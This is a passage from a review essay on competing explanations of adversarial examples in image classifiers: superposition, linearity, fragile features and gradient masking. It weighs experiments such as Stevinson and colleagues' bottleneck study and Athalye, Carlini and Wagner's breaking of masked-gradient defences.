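This method changes the data as well as the superposition, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, because fewer of its output units are active. They also tested the reverse direction, using adversarial training to see how robustness affects superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension for the same kind of data, and in the networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

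*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation of this second result in which the fall in superposition is a side effect of becoming robust, not its cause. On this account, adversarial training discards the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and superposition falls because fewer features are left to store. The paper uses a version of the toy task with 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested, while ordinary networks dropped none in two of those settings.

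But Elimadi's design makes this outcome almost certain. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input. Its length is therefore about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attacker can erase such a feature completely, so storing it is of little use. He also chose settings in which adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how general the effect is.

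### The dip at opposite pairs

In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, vulnerability dropped sharply when the features formed antipodal pairs, with two features sharing a dimension and pointing in opposite directions. Such a network has more superposition than one that gives each feature its own dimension, so the simplest version of the account predicts that vulnerability should keep rising. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount, and list the drop among the findings that need further study.

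The interference sum suggests a possible reason. A feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker can't add up many small contributions. The overlap is also negative, so activating one feature pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, and the output unit sets negative values to zero. The interference therefore has no effect unless both features are active.

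### Should wider networks be more robust?

Researchers also disagree about what the account predicts about how a network's shape affects its robustness. If narrow layers have to pack their features more densely, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones with the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to beat the earlier record was also deeper than its predecessor and half as wide, though it was trained on more images.

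Defenders of the account reply that superposition depends on the number of features a network stores relative to its neurons, so two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics counter that a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron if it has to carry the same information as a wide one. Neither side can make a definite prediction without a way to count the features in a real network.

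*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a toy task in which the features can be counted. Networks received evidence for several classes, passed it through a small number of hidden units, and had to identify the class with the most evidence. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
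|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes per hidden unit made the networks much easier to fool. Wider networks did better at the same ratio, except when every class had its own unit. In that case, 1,000 attempts produced no true adversarial example, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The accuracies for one class per unit are below 100% partly because they also count mistakes on clean inputs.

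Results from the same networks may explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When inputs tended to be active together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks carried over. In this task, most attacks carried over between networks trained on the same kind of data only when the networks also arranged their features in the same way.

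Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack from the overlaps between features, and the perturbations that PGD found matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because their formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. In a linear network, that gradient is the best L2 attack on the difference whether or not the features overlap.

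### Superposition in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis couldn't manipulate superposition in a real network, so they looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with the same number of directions.

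They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But robust networks may keep less information about an image, which would make their activations easier to compress by any method. Comparing the autoencoders with a method that doesn't assume superposition, such as principal components, would help distinguish between these explanations.

They also counted how many dictionary directions an image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But FGSM examples activated only 128, so not every attack activates many more directions.

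Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in image classifiers, though only in the last layer. They trained vision transformers in which all information about the image passes through a bottleneck just before the class scores. The directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes must overlap heavily when the bottleneck has two units, but need not overlap at all when it has ten.

The overlaps predicted how attacks affect classes other than the original and the target. When an attack turns a truck into a car, for instance, it may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". The correlation between the predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. The pattern also held for two other architectures and three other image collections. In a ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while clean accuracy stayed above 94%, so poor accuracy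 in narrow networks doesn't explain the pattern.

But reducing the overlap did not make the networks much more robust. The attacks in this table are PGD at 2/255, and the last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

| Bottleneck units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
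| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly moved. The figures are just as hard to explain by superposition, because the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet attacks succeeded about as often as before. Interference in the last layer influences which perturbations an attacker finds, but after most of it is removed, the attacker can find others that work equally well. Some of these could exploit superposition in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control.

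Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause. To support that, someone would have to reduce superposition throughout an image classifier, without adversarial training, and find that the classifier became robust.

### Verdicts

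| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty training | Ordinary networks are fragile even where an accurate, robust classifier exists | Partly confirmed | True of all 15 generated datasets, but nobody knows the best classifier for natural photographs |
| Faulty training | Another method can learn a robust classifier from the same data | Partly confirmed | RBF SVMs did so on generated images, but were less accurate on CIFAR-10 pairs |
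| Random weights | The vulnerability of untrained networks survives ordinary training | Partly confirmed | Slopes on test images keep growing with image size, but the loss curves far more than the proofs assume |
| Feature averaging, as the only cause | Networks are robust when each class has a single cluster | Failed | A convolutional network was fragile on noisy copies of two faces |
| Superposition | Vulnerability rises with superposition | Partly confirmed | Holds in toy networks, except at antipodal pairs |
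| Superposition | Overlaps between class directions predict an attack's side effects | Partly confirmed | Correlation of 0.89 with a two-unit bottleneck, 0.16 with ten units |
| Superposition | Robust networks have activations that are easier to decompose | Partly confirmed | Holds in ResNet18, but only as a proxy for superposition |
| Superposition | Less overlap in the last layer makes an image classifier more robust | Failed | Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% |

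## Was any experiment decisive?

Stevinson and colleagues' test of superposition did not rule out an alternative explanation involving the earlier layers, and many other experiments on adversarial examples also leave alternatives open.

An experiment is crucial if rival explanations give clearly different probabilities to its outcome. Bayes' rule says how far a result should then shift opinion between two explanations, A and B:

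odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a researcher considers A and B equally likely. If both give the observed result a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however large or careful the experiment was. If A gives the result 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the odds become nine to one in favour of A. If B is so vague that it gives every outcome 0.5, while A still gives this one 0.9, the odds reach only 1.8 to one.

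Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger images need less change per pixel. The linear, gradient and concentration accounts all predicted this, so the finding gives little reason to favor one of them over the others.

### Several causes in one set of experiments

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to test several proposed causes side by side in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. For each cause, they changed one part of the network or its training data, attacked the resulting network with FGSM at increasing strength, and in most cases compared accuracy. When they changed the network, they also recorded its confidence, because they consider a confident error worse than an unsure one.

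Li and colleagues tested linearity by varying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in small networks trained on MNIST digits. If large linear coefficients magnify a perturbation, stronger decay should reduce the damage. The accuracy curves for different amounts of decay crossed repeatedly as the attack grew, so they showed no clear effect. The confidence curves for those amounts were well separated, and Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers.

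Li and colleagues next suspected the requirement that class probabilities add up to 1. A softmax output layer enforces this, so a network that assigns low probability to nine digits must assign high probability to the tenth, even if the image shows no digit. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. This lowered the network's confidence under attack. The network was more accurate than with the softmax for perturbations below about 0.1 per pixel, but less accurate for larger ones.

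Neither change explained the loss of accuracy, so they made both at once, using two new output layers. These layers compare an image's internal features with learned reference points, and the response falls with distance along a bell curve, much as in the RBF networks of 2014. The final layer has no linear weights, and the class probabilities need not add to 1. Under strong attacks, accuracy levelled off well above that of networks with an ordinary output layer, while confidence kept falling.

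Li and colleagues also suspected that a network bends its decision boundary to fit a few awkward training images, creating narrow "bridges" where its answers are unreliable. They trained ten shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that all ten misclassified. A deeper network trained without these images was more accurate under attack than one trained on the full set or one trained with the same number of random images removed. It was slightly less accurate on clean images.

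The experiment on the number of classes used nine digit classifiers, the first trained on only 0s and 1s and each later one on one more digit. Robustness fell as the number of classes rose, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000.

The last experiment varied how far apart the classes were. Li and colleagues built three sets of images with 11 classes each and trained a ResNet-50 on each set. In the first set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images of different classes could be very similar. In the second, the classes were ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class contained images of random pixels drawn from its own band of brightness, about 24 levels wide. The networks were most robust on the bands and least robust on the styles. When the researchers made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

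### What the changes altered

Weight decay is a poor way to control linearity, because a linear function with small weights is just as linear as one with large weights. Shrinking the weights can also lower confidence without moving the decision boundary. If two classes have scores 4 apart, a softmax gives the higher one a probability of 98%. Halving every weight in the last layer reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%, but the network classifies every image as it did before, so the nearest adversarial example is exactly as close. The separation between the confidence curves may reflect little more than this rescaling.

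Other results fit too many explanations to decide between them. Almost any account would predict that more classes make attacks easier, because with two digits guessing is right half the time and an attack has only one wrong answer to reach, whereas with ten digits it has nine. The images that ten networks all get wrong probably include mislabelled ones, so the benefit of removing them also fits the view that memorising noise makes a network fragile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test is indirect, since they never located the bridges.

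The experiment on class distances has the best design, because it includes a change that should improve robustness and one that should reduce it. Li and colleagues point out that studies of defences usually include only the first kind. A defence may help for reasons unrelated to the cause it targets, but that is less likely if strengthening the supposed cause also makes the network less robust. However, the result for the bands follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A classifier that measures average brightness can withstand a change of about 12 levels to every pixel, because that is half the distance between neighbouring bands.

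The choice of attack limits all of these findings. Li and colleagues used FGSM partly because a strong attack might have erased the differences between their networks. But if a difference disappears under a stronger attack, the networks differed only in how well one gradient step works against them. One step can also miss much of a network's vulnerability, as it did with the ordinary ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

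### Gradient masking

Adversarial training with too few attack steps can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. This effect is called gradient masking, and rounding is a simpler way to produce it. If a network first rounds each pixel to one of ten levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient then gives an attack no direction in which to change the pixels, even though a slightly larger change would push a pixel to the next level and might change the network's answer.

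Gradient masking can be unintentional, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out. Serban and colleagues note that networks whose weights take only two values sometimes seem more robust than ordinary ones because they mask their gradients more strongly. Masking can also be partial, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring its extent. The extent matters when two explanations differ by only a few points of robust accuracy.

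Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all claimed by their designers to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, using the designers' own perturbation budgets. Where a defence contained a step like rounding, they ran the network as usual but computed the gradient as if the step were a smooth ramp. Where a defence made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them.

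Two of the broken defences had seemed to confirm an explanation of adversarial examples. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) designed one of them, *Thermometer Encoding*, to break the linearity that, on the linear account, causes adversarial examples. Their team included Ian Goodfellow, who had proposed that account. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16%, and they reported evidence that the decision boundaries had become more nonlinear.

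Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. There was already a clue in the original results, where adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than an attack designed with full knowledge of the encoded network did.

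PixelDefend seemed to support the off-manifold accounts in the same way. It argued that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions where natural images are improbable, and used a generative model to move each input to a more probable image nearby. It reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, but the new attack reduced this to 9%.

Masking is a problem because it makes a good result more likely when the explanation is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defence looks robust with probability 0.9 if the explanation behind it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If a weak attack raises the second probability to 0.8, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 1.1, and the result is almost no evidence for the explanation. The broken defences don't refute the explanations behind them either. Thermometer encoding, for example, may have failed to remove the kind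 of linearity that matters.

### What a fair test needs

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
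- A much larger budget hardly increases the damage.

Li and colleagues saw a levelling-off with their bell-curve output layers that resembles the last sign. A bell curve is nearly flat far from its centre, so its gradient there can be too small to guide an attack. The networks may still have been more robust, but testing with FGSM alone can't establish that.

A fair test therefore needs an attack with enough small steps to converge. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. The test also needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete with full knowledge of how it works. When several attacks are available, an image should count as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each leave 70% accuracy but fool entirely different images, the robust accuracy is at most 40%.

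Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks, but most certified defences cover only one way of measuring perturbations (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*).

To test a supposed cause, researchers also have to measure whether their change altered it. Weight decay, for example, did not alter linearity. They should strengthen the cause as well as weaken it, and compare networks with similar accuracy on clean images.

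### The main candidates

| Experiment | Claim it targeted | Rivals it could separate | Loophole left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on relabelled images (Ilyas and colleagues) | Perturbations are meaningless quirks | Overfitting and fragile features | It doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from fragile features |
| Attacks that fool only one network (Nakkiran) | All adversarial examples reverse useful features | The universal and partial versions of the claim | The attack seeks out such examples, so their usual share is unknown |
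| Images with a known best classifier (Richardson and Weiss) | The data make fragility unavoidable | Geometry and faulty training | Natural photographs may differ from the generated images |
| Measured concentration (Mahloujifar and colleagues; Prescott and colleagues) | Even a small error region is close to most images | Unavoidable and avoidable vulnerability | Nobody may be able to learn the robust classifier |
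| Ordinary training on 550,000 images (Carmon and colleagues) | Ordinary networks are fragile for lack of data | Too little data and the wrong training objective | A vastly larger dataset might still help |
| One gradient step against twenty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | The loss is nearly linear within the budget | Linear and curved boundaries | Linearity may still matter for much smaller perturbations |
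| Less overlap in the last layer (Stevinson and colleagues) | Overlapping class directions cause the vulnerability | Superposition in the last layer and other causes | Earlier layers may still contain superposition |

The experiment with relabelled images came closest to being decisive, because its result would be very unlikely if adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks. But the linear account and superposition are both compatible with that result, so it does much less to distinguish either of them from the fragile-features account.

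Carmon and colleagues' control also counted strongly against a strong version of the data account. But none of the seven experiments distinguishes all the main explanations from one another.

### "All" and "some"

The claim that all adversarial examples reverse useful features was easy to refute because it almost ruled out examples like Nakkiran's. Engstrom and colleagues defend the weaker claim that only some do, which would have been consistent with the evidence whether or not he had found his examples. Testing the weaker claim would require a numerical prediction, such as the share of ordinary PGD examples that depend on useful features.

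A single case could also refute a claim about what robustness requires. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't be robust unless the sets of images it assigns to each class have about as few dimensions as human concepts do. A highly robust network with high-dimensional sets would be such a case.

Vulnerability may also have several causes at once, which makes negative results hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented distances, that fragile features put the nearest wrong answer 0.2 from an image, a tilted boundary puts another 0.3 away, and an attacker can move the image by up to 0.5. Removing either cause alone doesn't protect the image, because the attacker can still use the other. A researcher who tried each remedy separately and measured only robust accuracy would conclude that neither was a cause, although removing both might make the network robust.

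Measuring the distance to the nearest error would show part of this, since that distance rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the fragile features are removed. A fuller design would compare four networks: one with both causes, two with one cause each, and one with neither. Li and colleagues were right to remove linear weights and the sum-to-one rule together, but they needed a stronger attack.

One result from toy networks suggests that adversarial examples may have more than one cause. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. As they suggest, the pattern of overlaps may explain the extra robustness, but adversarial training could equally have changed something unrelated to superposition.

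### Real patterns or artefacts?

The relabelled images also leave open what the fragile features are. Researchers have mostly treated them as either real patterns in the photographs or noise that a network has mistaken for a pattern. Philosophical work adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the way an instrument processes a signal.

The experiment with relabelled images can't distinguish an artefact from a pattern that exists independently of the network, because an artefact can also be informative. For example, when engineers approximate a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, even though it gives the wrong value for the signal there. A fragile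 feature could likewise help a network to predict "cat" while being a by-product of how networks process images, and networks trained on relabelled images would learn that feature too.

Tracing a fragile feature to a design choice would help show whether the classifier needs it. Early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to one operation in the network and reduced by replacing it. If a similar change removed a fragile feature without lowering accuracy on unaltered images, the feature would look more like an artefact than evidence the classifier needed.

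Researchers can also look for the same feature with very different methods, as social scientists do when they have no fully reliable instrument. A pattern that only one family of methods detects is more likely to be an artefact of that family. Fragile features perform poorly in learning without labels, which is weak evidence that they are such artefacts.
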